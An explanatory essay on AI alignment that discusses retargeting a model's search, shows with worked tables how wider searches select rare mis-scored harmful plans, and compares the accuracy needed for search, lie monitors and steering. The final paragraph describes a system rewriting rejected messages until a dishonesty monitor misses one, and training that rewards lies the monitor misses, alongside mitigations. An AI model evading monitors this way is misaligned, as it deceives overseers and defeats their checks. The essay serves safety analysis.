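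One critic of the proposal noted that people can already retarget a chatbot by changing its prompt, and thought alignment would not be much of a problem if that kept working in far more capable systems. But it only works on systems that follow their prompts, and the worry is about systems that only appear to follow them.

The proposal also benefits little from unfinished interpretability tools. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the critic compared it with debate, a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. If the tools reveal only that one debater is thinking about making pathogens, the other can tell the judge, who then knows something important. The same information is of little use for retargeting a search.

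### Selecting for error

Wentworth doesn't think his proposal is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because even a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. A search picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the concept overrates it. A concept that is nearly right about typical plans could therefore still lead the search to a bad one.

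In a mild case, each score is the plan's true benefit plus a small random error. Suppose both follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 unit for the benefit and half a unit for the error. The top-scoring plan out of ten has, on average, a true benefit 1.4 units above the mean and an error of 0.3. The top-scoring plan out of a million has a true benefit of about 4.4 units above the mean and an error of 1.1. The larger search therefore selects a larger error, but it also finds a much better plan.

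Rare, large errors are far worse. Suppose ordinary plans have benefits spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the measure scores them perfectly. But one plan in 1,000 is very harmful, with a true benefit of −50, and the measure scores it 12.

| Plans compared | Chance that the winner is harmful | Average true benefit of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1% | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 |
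| 1,000 | 63% | −27.9 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −50.0 |

The measure is exactly right for 99.9% of plans in every row. Choosing the best of ten plans is clearly better than picking one at random, but choosing the best of 1,000 is disastrous on average. Results get worse at the same error rate because a wider search is more likely to include at least one plan that the measure gets wrong.

A search that improves its plans step by step could reach the harmful ones much sooner than one that draws plans at random. People could also miss the danger if they tested the measure on random plans, since a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of including no harmful ones.

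Errors in a learned concept of values may well be of this rare but serious kind. A concept that confuses wellbeing with smiling would give sensible answers about ordinary life, where the two usually occur together, but a powerful search could find unusual plans that produce many smiles and little wellbeing.

In the discussion under his post with Bensinger, Soares agreed that AI systems would learn a pretty good concept of what people want without much trouble. But he thought the concept would probably not be good enough for developers to pick out and have the system optimise for, even if they could look through all of the system's concepts. A concept learned from data is more likely to reflect what people think they want than what they would want if they were closer to the people they wish to be.

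### The accuracy each use requires

Soares's objection applies mainly to full optimisation. A monitor for lies has to catch enough lies to justify the false alarms, which doesn't require a model of what people would want if they were wiser. Reviewers can also correct many of its mistakes.

Modest steering also tolerates more error. Suppose a steering vector of length 1 has a component of 0.9 along benevolence and 0.44 along obedience, a perpendicular direction. Doubling the strength doubles the unwanted push towards obedience, but developers can measure and limit that push. Because the vector is fixed, steering also doesn't select for the situations in which the error does the most damage.

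The accuracy needed in a search depends on how many plans the search can consider. In the example above, keeping the chance of a harmful winner below 1% requires an error rate of about one in 1,000 for ten plans, but one in 100 million for a million plans. By the 3/n rule, confirming the rate for a million plans with random tests would require people to check about 300 million plans and find no errors.

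Monitoring and modest steering can probably work with a less accurate concept, as long as the system isn't also searching for ways around them. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of dishonest messages, and a system rewrites each rejected message until one gets through. If the misses are independent, the system has a 65% chance of getting a dishonest message through within ten attempts. Training can have the same effect more slowly. Developers who reward a system for avoiding alarms may teach it to be honest, or to write the kind of lie that the monitor misses. They can reduce the risk by keeping the monitor's readings out of training, and by having a person look at the first rejected message before the system writes a second.
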